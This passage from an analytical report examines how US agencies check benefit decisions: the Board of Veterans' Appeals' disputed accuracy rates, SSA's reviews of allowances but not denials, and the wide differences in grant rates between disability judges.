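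The reviews could have prevented few appeals, because the team recorded so few errors. Suppose the team found errors in 6 percent of drafts and veterans would have appealed those drafts as often as any others. Even if the memoranda had prevented all of those appeals, the appeal rate would have fallen only from 10 to 9.4 percent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this programme but weaker evidence against a stricter one. It could also miss a benefit if judges applied what they learned from a memorandum to later cases, because most of those cases would be unreviewed and both groups would improve together.

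### How the Board could report 94 percent

For over a decade the Board reported accuracy rates between 91 and 95 percent. In 2018 it reported 94 percent, although its output had risen by 62 percent in a year, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. Two of the study's researchers criticised the figure in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article on the website of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). They reported that the court found defective explanations six times as often as the review team did in the same decisions. The court sent back about three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error.

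Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the court's remand rate does not apply to all the Board's work. But selection cannot explain the first comparison, in which the reviewers and the court looked at the same decisions, and it does not easily reconcile the totals. The Board told GAO that veterans appeal fewer than 8 percent of its decisions, and GAO found that the court remanded about 80 percent of appealed cases. Together, these figures mean the court returns about six of every 100 decisions the Board issues. At 94 percent accuracy, only six of every 100 decisions would contain errors, so the unappealed decisions would have to be almost perfect. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, cite evidence from the experiment that errors were instead about as common in unappealed decisions as in all decisions.

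The law requires the Board to give adequate "reasons or bases" for its findings, and about three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for remand concern this requirement. Because adequacy is a matter of degree, reviewers can accept increasingly thin explanations without changing the written standard. They also had a reason to be lenient, since every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. After studying internal records, Ho and colleagues concluded that the programme's failure was "likely by design", because the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors.

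VA's general counsel questioned the Board's accuracy rates in 2010 because remands were so common, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys sent congressional committees a statement of no confidence, citing higher production quotas, mismanagement and poor training. Ames said talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

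The Board replies that a remand does not prove a decision was wrong. Most remands come from an agreement between the veteran's lawyer and VA's lawyers, which the court's clerk approves without a judge examining the case. Sometimes the law has changed since the Board decided. The court reverses outright in only one or two dozen cases a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Ridgway and Ames (2018) support part of this defence in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, where they argue that the court remands so many cases because it misreads a 1947 Supreme Court decision about how judges should review agencies.

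These are good reasons not to call 80 percent of appealed decisions wrong, but they are a weaker defence of the review programme. Court officials told GAO that when VA agrees to a remand, it is generally acknowledging an error or a need for more information. Reducing remands was also one of the programme's goals, so having no effect on them counts against it even if the court is too demanding.

### What GAO found in 2023

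GAO examined the Board's figures for fiscal years 2019 to 2022 and could not verify the accuracy rates for 2019 and 2020. The Board had lost the original counts of cases with errors. Staff tried to reconstruct them from old memoranda and emails, but the results did not match the rates the Board had given GAO. One official calculated the rates, with no written procedure and nobody to check the work. The Board also supplied two versions of its error log. For 2020, one listed 208 errors and the other 199, and officials could not explain the difference.

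The sampling was sound. About 137 cases a month give a margin of error of five percentage points, or about 1.5 points over a year. In fiscal year 2022 reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, which Congress created in 2017 and VA introduced in 2019. The accuracy rate was 91.9 percent against a target of 92, a difference far too small to show whether the Board had missed its target. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under the newer system contained an error at the draft stage, when reviews took place. Judges may have corrected some of these errors before veterans received the decisions, but they could ignore the reviewers' advice, and at that time the Board did not record whether they acted on it.

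The Board's reviewers and the court also found different kinds of errors. In fiscal years 2020 to 2022, 31 percent of the errors that reviewers recorded in newer appeals were improper remands, in which a judge unnecessarily sent a case back to VBA. Another 26 percent were failures to address an issue or an argument. The court mostly objected to inadequate explanations. Correcting improper remands saves VBA work and spares veterans a delay, but it would do little to reduce the number of cases the court returns. The Board had not studied the causes of either kind of error. Decisions on matters outside the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20 percent of errors to 4 percent in 2022, and officials did not know why.

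### The dispute over consistency

GAO made four recommendations, and the Board rejected only the one to study how to evaluate the consistency of its judges' decisions. It said that forcing judges to be consistent would breach codes of judicial conduct, and that results should vary because the facts of each case do. It also argued that remand counts are a poor measure of a judge's performance, and that consistency is hard to define at any level, since legal scholars had found wide variation among the court's own judges. It accepted, however, that judges should consistently cite the right legal authority.

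These would be strong objections to a rule about results, but GAO had asked only for a study. In 2002 it had suggested that VA give the same hypothetical claims to many adjudicators and see how much their answers differed, without affecting any real case. VA called consistency an important goal but did not say how it would measure it. A 1997 review had already given VA a reason to study the question. Staff from VBA and the Board examined about 50 cases in which the Board had granted benefits that regional offices had refused. They concluded that most of the grants rested on the same evidence, which the two sides had weighed differently.

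The Board has since improved its record-keeping. According to GAO's updates on the recommendations, a written procedure from December 2024 requires more than one official to take part in the calculation and someone in the budget office to certify it. The Board now calls its measure the "quality assurance rate". Judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and the Board reports a "compliance rate" based on what they say they have done or will do. Officials describe this rate as high, but it would be worth comparing some of the judges' answers with the decisions that veterans received.

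GAO closed two recommendations but still listed two as open, those on consistency and on studying the causes of errors and remands. The Board has hired a consultant for the study and sends judges monthly reports on their remanded decisions. In December 2025, members of the U.S. House introduced the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, which would require the Board to identify the factors behind remands in its annual report.

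Software has been another obstacle. The Board had asked VA's technology office to make Caseflow, its appeals system, calculate the accuracy rate automatically. VA's inspector general later found problems with Caseflow's reporting and functions (*VA Can Strengthen Appeals Processing and Tracking by Improving Caseflow Program Management*, 2025). The technology office had no overall plan for developing the system and restricted the Board's direct access to its developers.

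### Regional accuracy and automated claims processing

VA regional offices cut the average time to decide a claim from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 78.6 days at the end of May 2026, according to the veterans' organisation American Legion (2026). Accuracy has also improved, according to officials. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that a senior VBA official told Congress AI-assisted tools had helped raise the issue-based accuracy rate to 93.95 percent, the best 12-month figure in two years.

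VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records for evidence and prepares a summary for the rater, who still makes the decision. VA introduced it for conditions linked to toxic exposure and has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes. In 2023 the inspector general found that it failed to recognise duplicate evidence, picked up false evidence and missed relevant information, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA made changes, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. A former rater told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed.

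The accuracy figures are weak evidence for the tool's effect. Issue-level accuracy was about 97 percent in the spring of 2022, fell to 90 percent by the end of the Biden administration, and has recovered to about 94. During those years VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors, took on a large volume of toxic-exposure claims under a new law, the PACT Act, and required overtime. The recovery may reflect new staff getting better at the work. VA could separate these explanations by randomly assigning similar claims to raters with and without the tool's summaries. Reviewers would then need to search the full files, because a reviewer who relied on the same summary would miss the same record.

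VA quality specialists review three to five random claims from each rater every month. At four claims a month, a year's estimate for a rater whose true accuracy is 84 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The reviews provide enough claims to find examples for training, but too few to distinguish most raters by accuracy.

According to *What Does the VA OIG's FY 2025 Report Mean for Veterans Claims*, a summary by the law firm CCK Law, the inspector general cited $518 million in improper payments in VA's separate pension programme, a figure that can include underpayments. The inspector general also found $1.4 million in costs from unwarranted medical examinations in toxic-exposure claims. An error rate by issue would not show these amounts, because it counts large and small overpayments equally.

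VBA now corrects some errors through supplemental claims, in which a veteran submits new evidence. It handled 50,102 of these claims in fiscal year 2019 and 685,669 in 2025, and about half were granted at least in part, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*. As with British appeals, a different decision based on new evidence does not show that the first was wrong. But if the new evidence was a service record that VA could have found, the original decision was faulty. VA could estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of successful supplemental claims.

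## Checking grants more closely than denials

SSA and VA draw random samples that can catch both wrong allowances and wrong denials, but SSA's largest review covers only allowances. In this pre-effectuation review, federal reviewers check about half of state agencies' allowances before the first payment. No comparable requirement covers denials. In fiscal year 2024, reviewers checked 354,496 allowances, about 12 times the number of cases in the random accuracy sample.

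### What Congress requires

Disability Insurance grew so fast in the early and mid-1970s that it strained its trust fund. In 1980 Congress ordered SSA to review a share of state allowances before they took effect. The share was 15 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second and 65 percent after that, according to GAO's *SSA Could Save Millions by Targeting Reviews of State Disability Decisions* (1990). SSA began with the riskiest types of allowance but switched to random selection when the share reached 65 percent, partly because picking cases had become a burden on the state agencies. Reviewers told GAO that they then spent part of their time on obvious allowances.

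Later in 1990 Congress rewrote the rule. SSA must now review at least 50 percent of allowances and, as far as feasible, choose those most likely to be incorrect, according to section 221 of the Social Security Act as given in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*. Congress later extended the rule to adults on SSI, and the required share reached 50 percent in fiscal year 2008, according to the U.S. Code as published on CustomsMobile. SSA may also review denials, but the Act sets no minimum for them.

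If the examiner had found that the warehouse worker could do only sedentary work and allowed her claim, the claim would have been a likely choice for review. GAO found that allowances for back injuries were especially prone to error, as were allowances that depended on age, schooling and work history as well as medical findings. One state examiner told SSA's inspector general that "Medical Vocational cases over age 50 seem to get picked".

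As in the random reviews, the state agency must correct or contest any case that reviewers return. Some allowances stand once the agency adds the missing evidence. In 2024 reviewers returned 14,616 allowances, and SSA expected 5,707 of them to become denials. When GAO described the process, SSA reviewed cases before notifying claimants, so the warehouse worker would have learned only that SSA had denied her claim. She could then appeal like any other denied claimant.

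### How SSA calculates the savings

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal year 2024 estimates lifetime federal savings of $919 million. The reviews cost $60 million, or $74 million with the resulting appeals, so SSA estimates a return of about $12 per dollar. The savings include a few million dollars from reviewing decisions to continue benefits.

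| Fiscal year | Allowances reviewed | Changed to denials | Still denied after appeals (estimate) | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 319,629 | 6,360 | 3,645 | $975 million |
| 2023 | 317,921 | 5,438 | 3,086 | $824 million |
| 2024 | 354,496 | 5,707 | 3,143 | $919 million |

SSA counts the people who are still denied after all appeals and estimates the present value of the benefits they would otherwise have received over their lifetimes, including Medicare, the federal health insurance that comes with Disability Insurance.

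GAO estimated that the reviews produced a net saving of $55.3 million for 1988. Reviewers returned 4,069 initial allowances, and about 54 percent, or 2,197, became denials. GAO expected 60 percent of these, or 1,318 people, to remain denied after appeals. At an average of $76,364 each, allowing for death and recovery, the savings came to about $101 million. GAO subtracted 32 percent for people who would later succeed with a new claim, which left $68.5 million, and then subtracted the $13.2 million cost of the reviews.

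The 60 percent figure came from tracing claimants whose allowances were reversed on review. In the first half of 1987, reviewers turned 923 initial allowances into denials, and 373 of those claimants, or 40 percent, won benefits on appeal. SSA's 2024 figures imply that about 45 percent of such claimants will win. Either judges are too generous to these claimants or reviewers are too strict, and as in the 1982 study, it is not possible to tell which from the numbers. In either case, those who win on appeal have waited for benefits that the state agency had already allowed.

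A denial also counts as a saving if the claimant gives up. If the warehouse worker is disabled but too ill to appeal, her lost benefits count the same as money withheld from someone fit for work.

Savings were also part of the case for extending the reviews to SSI. In 2005 the Social Security Administration (SSA) told the Speaker of the House that the change would save $493 million in SSI over ten years and nearly $639 million in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. SSA now estimates that the 2024 reviews will slightly increase federal Medicaid spending, because many states cover poor adults whether or not they are disabled, and the federal government pays a larger share for those who qualify without a disability. Reviews of SSI-only claims return $3.30 for each dollar spent, compared with $14 for reviews of Disability Insurance claims.

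### What one-sided checking does to 1,000 claims

Suppose a state agency decides 1,000 claims, allowing 400 and denying 600, and 5 percent of the decisions in each group are wrong. The agency has wrongly allowed 20 claims and wrongly denied 30, so it should have allowed 410.

The agency can carry out 200 reviews. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers choose cases at random within each group and find every error in the files they open.

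| Cases reviewed | Wrong allowances left | Wrong denials left | Total errors | Allowance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 allowances | 10 | 30 | 40 | 39% |
| 100 of each | 15 | 25 | 40 | 40% |
| 200 denials | 20 | 20 | 40 | 41% |

Each way of using the 200 reviews corrects ten decisions. Reviewing only allowances moves the allowance rate away from the correct 41 percent, and better targeting moves it further away. If reviewers found all 20 wrong allowances, total errors would fall to 30, but the rate would drop to 38 percent. Reviewing only denials brings the rate to 41 percent but leaves 40 people with the wrong decision, so the overall rate can be correct even when individual decisions are wrong.

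Reviewers miss some errors. In 1988 they returned 2.2 percent of the initial allowances in the mass review, compared with 3.1 percent in the random accuracy sample. SSA staff explained that doctors looked at nearly every file in the accuracy sample but only about a third of those in the mass review.

### Can denied claimants protect themselves?

The main argument for checking grants more closely is that someone wrongly denied can appeal or apply again, but nobody appeals a wrong allowance, and payments can continue until retirement age. Since 1984, SSA has generally needed evidence of medical improvement to stop someone's benefits. A person who was never disabled may show no improvement, so the best time to catch the mistake is before the first payment.

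Appeals may also tilt later decisions towards allowance. Warshawsky, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that judges have more incentive to allow claims than to deny them because courts can review only denials. That argument supports checking judges' allowances, which SSA began doing in 1998 with a sample of several thousand a year, according to its Office of the Inspector General. It applies less strongly to state examiners, who deny most of the claims they decide.

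Appeals protect only claimants who file them, and in 2025 fewer than half of those denied at the first stage asked for reconsideration. Nobody knows how many of the rest were entitled to benefits. In the example, reviewing half the allowances leaves ten that are wrong. Wrong denials would fall from 30 to ten only if two-thirds of the wrongly denied claimants appealed and won.

Actual error rates make the imbalance larger. In the random sample for fiscal year 2006, federal reviews led state agencies to change 946 of 20,698 denials (4.6 percent) and 281 of 17,492 allowances (1.6 percent), according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Services Disability Decisions* (2008). At those rates, the 1,000 claims would include about 27 wrong denials and six wrong allowances. Checking half the allowances would leave about three wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten of the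 wrongly denied claimants would have to win on appeal to bring wrong denials down to the same number.

According to the inspector general's figures, pre-effectuation reviews, which target allowances that look suspect, changed 2.0 percent of the 265,185 initial allowances they covered that year. A randomly selected denial was therefore more than twice as likely to be changed as one of these allowances.

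The same pattern existed in 1988. GAO estimated that state agencies made 42,342 wrong decisions on Disability Insurance that year, of which more than 31,000 were denials. SSA's reviews corrected 47 percent of the wrong initial allowances. Subtracting the other corrections from the total leaves about 510 corrected denials, less than 2 percent of the wrong ones. GAO noted that some wrongly denied claimants would win on appeal, but it recommended only ways to catch more wrong allowances. The Department of Health and Human Services, which then included SSA, replied that it wanted to be free to assign reviewers wherever errors were most common, including to denials. When Congress rewrote the rule that year, it kept the minimum for allowances and added none for denials.

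The Social Security Administration's (SSA) targeted review of denials now helps some people who would never have appealed. SSA publishes the share of cases returned and the share that become allowances for fiscal years 2013 onwards. Congress has set no minimum for these reviews, so SSA can cut them whenever staff are short, but it must still review half the allowances.

### Do examiners allow less when reviewers watch allowances?

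Checking allowances could also change decisions that no reviewer sees, if examiners come to regard a denial as safer. The Social Security Administration (SSA) and GAO both believe the reviews improve examiners' work. SSA told Congress in its report for 2022 that feedback makes examiners more thorough and accurate, though it doesn't count this effect in the savings. In 1994 GAO credited the reviews with making allowances more accurate and saving more than $2 billion since 1980. It still called them an interim measure, because state agencies should ideally correct their own mistakes before a decision leaves the office.

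In 2008 the inspector general investigated a television report that SSA had a "culture to deny". Auditors interviewed 255 current employees at 31 state agencies and 132 people who had recently left. None of the current employees and three of the former ones said that anyone had encouraged them to deny claims. Twenty-six current employees thought the culture favoured allowing claims. The inspector general concluded that the evidence did not support the allegation.

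Other answers suggest a subtler pressure to deny claims. About a quarter of those interviewed said that federal reviews influenced how they handled claims. Twenty-two of the 155 current examiners, and 22 of the 111 former ones, said they did more work to develop and document claims because reviewers were more likely to pick allowances and certain types of case. The extra work is useful if it uncovers a missing record. But examiners were also judged on output, and if an allowance takes longer to document than a denial, a busy examiner has a reason to deny a close claim even without being told to. One employee recalled being told to hurry on cases that would typically end in denial.

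The interviews do not show that examiners denied claims they would otherwise have allowed. Auditors chose which current employees to interview when they arrived, and staff may have been reluctant to admit to bias. The reviews also could not have caused the fall in state allowance rates during the late 1970s, because that fall happened before the reviews began.

Evidence from hearings shows that management can affect allowance rates, though by other means. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) studied a 22-percentage-point fall in judges' allowance rates after SSA began hiring from a new list of candidates in 2007 and training judges to follow its policies. Turnover and training explained 28 to 36 percent of the fall, or about six to eight points.

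The extension to SSI is a better test of whether examiners allow fewer claims when more of their allowances are reviewed. Reviews of SSI allowances rose in steps from 2006 to 2008, while the requirement for Disability Insurance stayed at 50 percent. If reviews have this effect, the SSI allowance rate should have fallen relative to the Disability Insurance rate. A researcher would need to compare similar claimants, because the recession that began in late 2007 changed who applied to both programmes.

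### What would justify unequal checking

The value of one more review depends on three quantities multiplied together:

value of a review = chance that it corrects a decision × chance that the error would otherwise have lasted × harm from a lasting error

According to SSA's 2024 figures, reviewers opened 354,496 allowance files to produce 3,143 lasting denials, or 113 reviews for each. In the 2006 random sample of denials, reviewers changed one decision for every 22 reviews. If half of those claimants would have won on appeal anyway, SSA would need 44 reviews to correct one lasting error. Checking denials would need as many reviews per lasting correction as checking allowances only if about four in five wrongly denied claimants would have won on appeal. These figures come from different years, and errors among denials may have become rarer since 2006.

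Both calculations assume that every changed decision corrects an error, which is not always true. About a quarter of the examiners interviewed in 2008 said they were more likely to reverse a decision after federal reviewers returned it, and some said they just did what they were told.

The harm from the two kinds of error is harder to compare. Judging by SSA's 2024 estimates, a lasting wrong allowance costs about $356,000 in a Disability Insurance case and $51,000 in an SSI-only case. A wrong denial deprives a disabled person of roughly the same amount. But Mashaw argued that equal sums do not mean equal harm. The warehouse worker may lose most of her income if SSA wrongly refuses her, while taxpayers share the cost of a wrong allowance. Mashaw also counted the lost work and public resentment that wrong allowances cause.

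Preventing one lasting wrong allowance takes 113 reviews, against 44 for one lasting wrong denial, so the wrong allowance would have to do about two and a half times as much harm to justify putting the next review into allowances. Congress may believe that it does. Savings estimates cannot show whether that is true, because they include only what the government spends and so always make reviewing denials look like a loss.

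Lowering the quota for allowance reviews might cost little. GAO calculated that 53,008 targeted reviews in 1988 would have saved $58 million, more than SSA saved with 186,666 random ones. Targeting 50 percent of initial allowances instead of 35 percent would have taken another 47,500 reviews and added only about $5 million in net savings. At the 2024 average of about $168 a review, SSA could check 50,000 denials for $8.4 million. If 4.6 percent were still wrong, even a random selection would find about 2,300 people whose claims the state agencies should have allowed.

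## Differences in grant rates between judges and between examiners

If the warehouse worker's claim reaches a hearing, her chances also depend on which judge she gets. SSA publishes each judge's results, so anyone can compare allowance rates without reading case files. Two judges' rates may differ by chance, because they hear different claimants, or because they decide similar claims differently. Even a real difference between judges does not by itself show that either is making mistakes.

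### The most generous and the strictest judges

The 1,062 judges in the September 2025 study by the SSA Office of the Inspector General allowed 57 percent of claims on average. The 12 most generous judges allowed between 88 and 95 percent, and the 12 strictest between 6 and 21 percent. One hearing office had a judge who allowed 91 percent and another who allowed 21 percent.

Auditors asked 27 hearing office employees to explain the differences between judges. Twelve said that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Nine mentioned health care, since claimants with better care have fuller medical files, and seven mentioned local conditions such as heavy industry. But local conditions cannot explain much of the difference. On average, the offices of the 12 most generous judges allowed about 60 percent of claims and those of the 12 strictest about 55 percent, while the allowance rates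 of the two groups of judges differed by 75 percentage points.

In fiscal year 2010, judges' grant rates ranged from 8.6 to 99.7 percent and averaged 67 percent, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017). The number of judges with rates above 70 percent fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023. The range has shrunk by only about three points since 2010, but it is a weaker sign of change because it depends only on the two judges with the highest and lowest rates.

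An individual judge's grant rate can also change. Of the 24 judges with the most extreme rates in 2010, six were still among the extremes in 2016, seven had moved closer to the average, and nine had left the agency. One judge's rate fell from 96 to 76 percent after SSA twice reviewed a selection of the judge's decisions and ordered training. The national average fell by 12 points over the same years, so the reviews may explain only part of the drop. Of the 24 judges at the extremes in 2016, SSA had hired 13 since 2010, including nine of the 12 strictest.

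### How much is luck?

Suppose a judge decides 250 claims in a year and would allow 57 percent of them in the long run. The formula for a sample's margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 250) = 6.1 percentage points

Chance alone would therefore usually put the judge's rate for the year between 51 and 63 percent. The judges in the 2025 study decided an average of 254 claims each. If all 1,062 judges had the same underlying rate, the highest result would probably have been near 67 percent and the lowest near 47 percent.

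Chance alone would also rarely keep the same judge at an extreme year after year. *Statistical Appendix to Report on Achieving Greater Consistency in Social Security Disability* (Krent and Morris, 2013), a study for the Administrative Conference, examined 1,509 judges over fiscal years 2009 to 2011. With dismissals counted in the denominator, the average grant rate was 56 percent, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 15 points. Three judges were in the top 1 percent in all three years, and five were in the bottom 1 percent. By chance alone, a given judge would have a one-in-a-million probability of being in the top 1 percent all three times.

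Krent and Morris also found that differences between judges accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the monthly share of cases that ended in a fully favourable decision. The other 40 percent was variation in the same judge's results from month to month. Differences between judges explain much less of the variation in single cases, because a judge closed about 45 cases a month, and averaging them smooths out most of the differences between claimants. A standard deviation of 15 points between judges is a variance of 0.0225, while a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 56 percent has a variance of 0.246, so differences between judges account for about 9 percent of the variance in single cases. The rest comes from the claims themselves and from anything that leads one judge to treat similar claims differently.

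Luck matters more when a judge has decided few claims. Statisticians allow for this by pulling each judge's rate towards the average, and they pull harder when there are fewer decisions:

adjusted rate = average + w × (judge's rate − average)

w = variance between judges ÷ (variance between judges + chance variance)

The chance variance is p × (1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the average rate and n is the number of decisions. If the standard deviation between judges is 15 points, w, the weight on a judge's own rate, is 0.96 for 250 decisions and 0.65 for 20. A judge who allowed 80 percent of 250 claims would have an adjusted rate of 79 percent, while one who allowed 80 percent of 20 claims would have an adjusted rate of 72 percent. Without this adjustment, a list of the judges with the most extreme rates would consist mostly of those who had decided few claims.

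### How comparable are the caseloads?

SSA's rotation rule is supposed to give judges in the same office similar claims. A claimant's postcode normally determines her hearing office, which gives the next case in the queue to the judge who most recently finished one. Judges do not pick cases, and a claimant cannot ask for a different judge. Whether she gets a strict or a generous judge therefore depends on who is free, not on her medical condition. Over hundreds of cases, each judge in an office should see about the same mix of ages, injuries and work histories. The rule does not make caseloads comparable between offices or between years.

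There are exceptions to rotation even within an office. Some cases, such as those of people with terminal illnesses, skip the queue. Offices do not rotate cases they expect to allow without a hearing, and the Appeals Council normally returns a remanded case to the judge who first decided it. Auditors who studied the 2010 outliers found departures from rotation in how offices handled dismissals and allowances without a hearing, and in how often judges saw the same representatives. Judges may also work for several offices. In the 2025 study, one list places the strictest judge in Orland Park, Illinois, and another apparently places the same judge in Las Vegas, where the judge made most decisions.

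Dismissals made after cases are assigned can distort comparisons between judges. One of the 12 most generous judges allowed 140 of the 160 cases decided (87.5 percent) but also dismissed 113. Counting those dismissals, the judge granted 51 percent of cases closed. The equivalent figure for all 1,062 judges was about 43 percent, so this judge was above average but far from extreme. A judge who readily dismisses the cases of people who miss hearings may remove many weak claims before they can count as denials.

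GAO dealt with these problems in a 2017 analysis of 3.3 million decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. It left out dismissals, remands, decisions without a hearing, and decisions by judges in their first year. Its statistical model held constant the claimant's age, education and main impairment, the hearing office, the judge's background, state unemployment and other factors, and pulled the estimates for judges with few cases towards the average. GAO compared judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles of grant rates so that a few extreme judges would not dominate the results.

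| What varies for a typical claim | Allowance rate at 5th percentile | Allowance rate at 95th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 42% | 88% | 46 points |
| The hearing office | 60% | 79% | 19 points |
| The main impairment | 42% | 88% | 46 points |

Before adjustment, the gap between judges was 55 points. It was still large after adjustment, which suggests that differences in caseload were a minor cause. SSA objected that GAO had concentrated on the extremes, but even between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the adjusted gap was 20 points. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles narrowed from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, though GAO could not establish whether the change was statistically significant.

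*Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts*, from TRAC, a data research centre at Syracuse University, makes a stronger claim in its title. GAO did find that a typical claimant's chances varied as much with the judge as with the main impairment. But a diagnosis is only one of the facts, and SSA's data did not record how severe an impairment was or how much the claimant could still do, so GAO's model could not distinguish mild back pain from crippling back pain. Rotation should give each judge a similar share of severe cases, so this gap does not spoil comparisons between judges, but it does limit what GAO's results can show about the judge's influence relative to all the facts.

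### Counting the claims that depend on who decides

The difference between two adjudicators' grant rates on the same claims is the minimum share of those claims they would decide differently. If one judge would allow 42 of 100 claims and another 88 of the same 100, they must disagree about at least 46. They would disagree about more, up to 70, if the strict judge allowed some claims the generous one refused.

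Economists use these gaps to study how benefits affect people. Because claimants do not choose their examiners, those assigned a lenient one are a good comparison group for similar claimants assigned a strict one. If the first group is more likely to receive benefits and less likely to work, the benefits are probably the reason. Researchers call a claimant "marginal" if a lenient decider would allow her claim and a strict one would not.

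Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, applied this method to state examiners. They matched Disability Insurance applications to the examiners who decided them and used each examiner's allowance rate as a measure of leniency. They assumed that assignment was random after controlling for applicants' observable characteristics, which matters if an office gives certain kinds of claim to certain examiners. They estimated that 23 percent of applicants were marginal, meaning that the choice of examiner could determine whether they entered the programme at all, even though many refused applicants can appeal.

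The estimate depends on the assumption that a lenient examiner would allow every claim a strict one would. The 1982 study gives reason to doubt this, because judges and the Appeals Council each allowed some claims that the other denied. When examiners disagree in this way, some of their disagreements cancel out in their allowance rates, so the share of claims whose outcome depends on the examiner is probably higher than the estimate.

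Maestas and colleagues also found that employment among marginal applicants would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits. If benefits never make anyone more likely to work, they kept 28 of every 100 marginal recipients from working and made no difference to whether the other 72 worked. A strict examiner could cite the 28 as people who were not disabled, but having a job does not always mean earning enough to fail the legal test. A lenient examiner could cite many of the 72 as people who were disabled, but some of them may have been out of work for reasons other than health.

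Studies of judges rely on the rotation rule. Economists Eric French and Jae Song studied appeals from the 1990s and found that the judge first assigned to a case also decided it 96 percent of the time. Hoynes and colleagues studied later appeals and found that an allowance reduced earnings by 12 to 15 percent less than French and Song had estimated. They interpreted this as a sign that judges had become stricter. When judges tighten their standards, the people on the borderline are in worse health than before, so they have less earning capacity to lose. Researchers can therefore use earnings to detect that the borderline moved, but not to determine where it legally belongs.

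### Does a disparity prove that someone is wrong?

If every claim has one right answer, and the two judges with grant rates of 91 and 21 percent received equally strong claims, they would disagree about at least 70 claims in every 100, and one of them would be wrong each time. The table shows how these errors would divide between the judges, depending on how many claimants are entitled.

| Claimants really entitled | Strict judge's errors per 100 claims | Generous judge's errors per 100 claims |
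|---|---|---|
| 21% | at least 0 | at least 70 |
| 57% | at least 36 | at least 34 |
| 91% | at least 70 | at least 0 |

Given this disparity, the two judges together must make at least 70 errors per 100 claims, but the disparity does not show how many each judge makes. Comparing the judges with the average rate does not settle this either, because the average itself changes. It fell from 67 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in 2023, so a judge who allowed 67 percent throughout would have gone from typical to generous without changing. Krent and Morris recommended examining any judge who is more than two standard deviations from the average for two years in a row, which in 2011 meant a rate below 23 or above 82 percent. This is a sensible way to choose which judges to examine first, but it would miss a mistake that most judges share.

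Defenders of the judges can reply that in close cases like the warehouse worker's, either answer may be acceptable, so a disparity proves nothing about either judge. SSA officials similarly told GAO that the variation was unsurprising, given the complexity of appeals and judges' independence.

The size of the gap makes this defence hard to accept in full. For neither judge to have erred, the law would have to permit either answer in at least 70 of every 100 claims. The statute would then decide fewer than a third of claims, and most of the others would depend on which judge was assigned. A judge must also choose the answer that the evidence supports better, even though the reviewing body must accept any answer supported by substantial evidence. Honest differences over close cases could easily explain a gap of five or ten points, but a gap of 70 points almost certainly includes errors.

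A difference in grant rates between two judges has what Mashaw called a demoralization cost, even if neither judge has made a mistake. Rotation gives every claimant in an office the same chance of drawing the more generous judge, but the outcome can still depend on which judge a claimant draws.

### Agreement with both extremes

The Office of the Inspector General concluded that high or low allowance rates do not in themselves indicate wrong decisions, partly because of how often the Appeals Council agreed with the 24 judges whose rates were unusually high or low. But the Council tests whether substantial evidence supports a decision, and either an allowance or a denial of the same claim can pass that test. Its agreement with judges at both extremes may therefore show only how wide a range of decisions the test allows.

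The agree rates, mostly above 70 percent, also leave room for many errors. If exactly 70 percent of each judge's decisions were sound, the judges who allowed 91 and 21 percent of claims could each be wrong in 30 of every 100. If the first judge's errors were all wrongful allowances and the second's were all wrongful denials, errors would account for 60 of the 70 points between their rates, leaving ten for legitimate differences of judgment.

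SSA also carries out focused reviews, in which it examines a selection of one judge's decisions after they have taken effect. It reviewed 35 to 61 decisions from each of seven of the 12 most generous judges and five of the 12 strictest. Reviewers identified findings without substantial evidence, gaps in the record and evidence that judges had not fully evaluated. The Office of the Inspector General did not check whether the reviewers were right. SSA does not choose judges for these reviews by allowance rate alone, so the results may not apply to the other outliers.

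The Mercatus Center argues that the problem lies with the generous judges. It cites evidence that judges with low allowance rates have their decisions remanded or reversed about as often as the average judge, while very high allowance rates are associated with poor decisions. The evidence on strict judges is weaker than it looks, because claimants appeal only decisions that go at least partly against them, and a strict judge makes many more of those. In fiscal year 2016 the Appeals Council remanded 13 percent of the decisions it reviewed. If claimants appealed every denial and the Council remanded every judge's decisions at that rate, a judge who denied 85 of 100 claims would have 11 remands, while an average judge who denied 43 would have about six.

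Federal court decisions could not settle whether the generous or the strict judges are right, because the courts are themselves inconsistent, as Krent and Morris (2016) found in *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals*. The Social Security Administration could learn more by having reviewers blindly re-decide random samples of allowances and denials from judges with very high, very low and near-average grant rates. If the reviewers refused many of the generous judges' allowances but upheld most of the strict judges' denials, that would be evidence that the generous judges allow too many claims, though only by the reviewers' standard.

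## Decisional independence and the Bellmon Review

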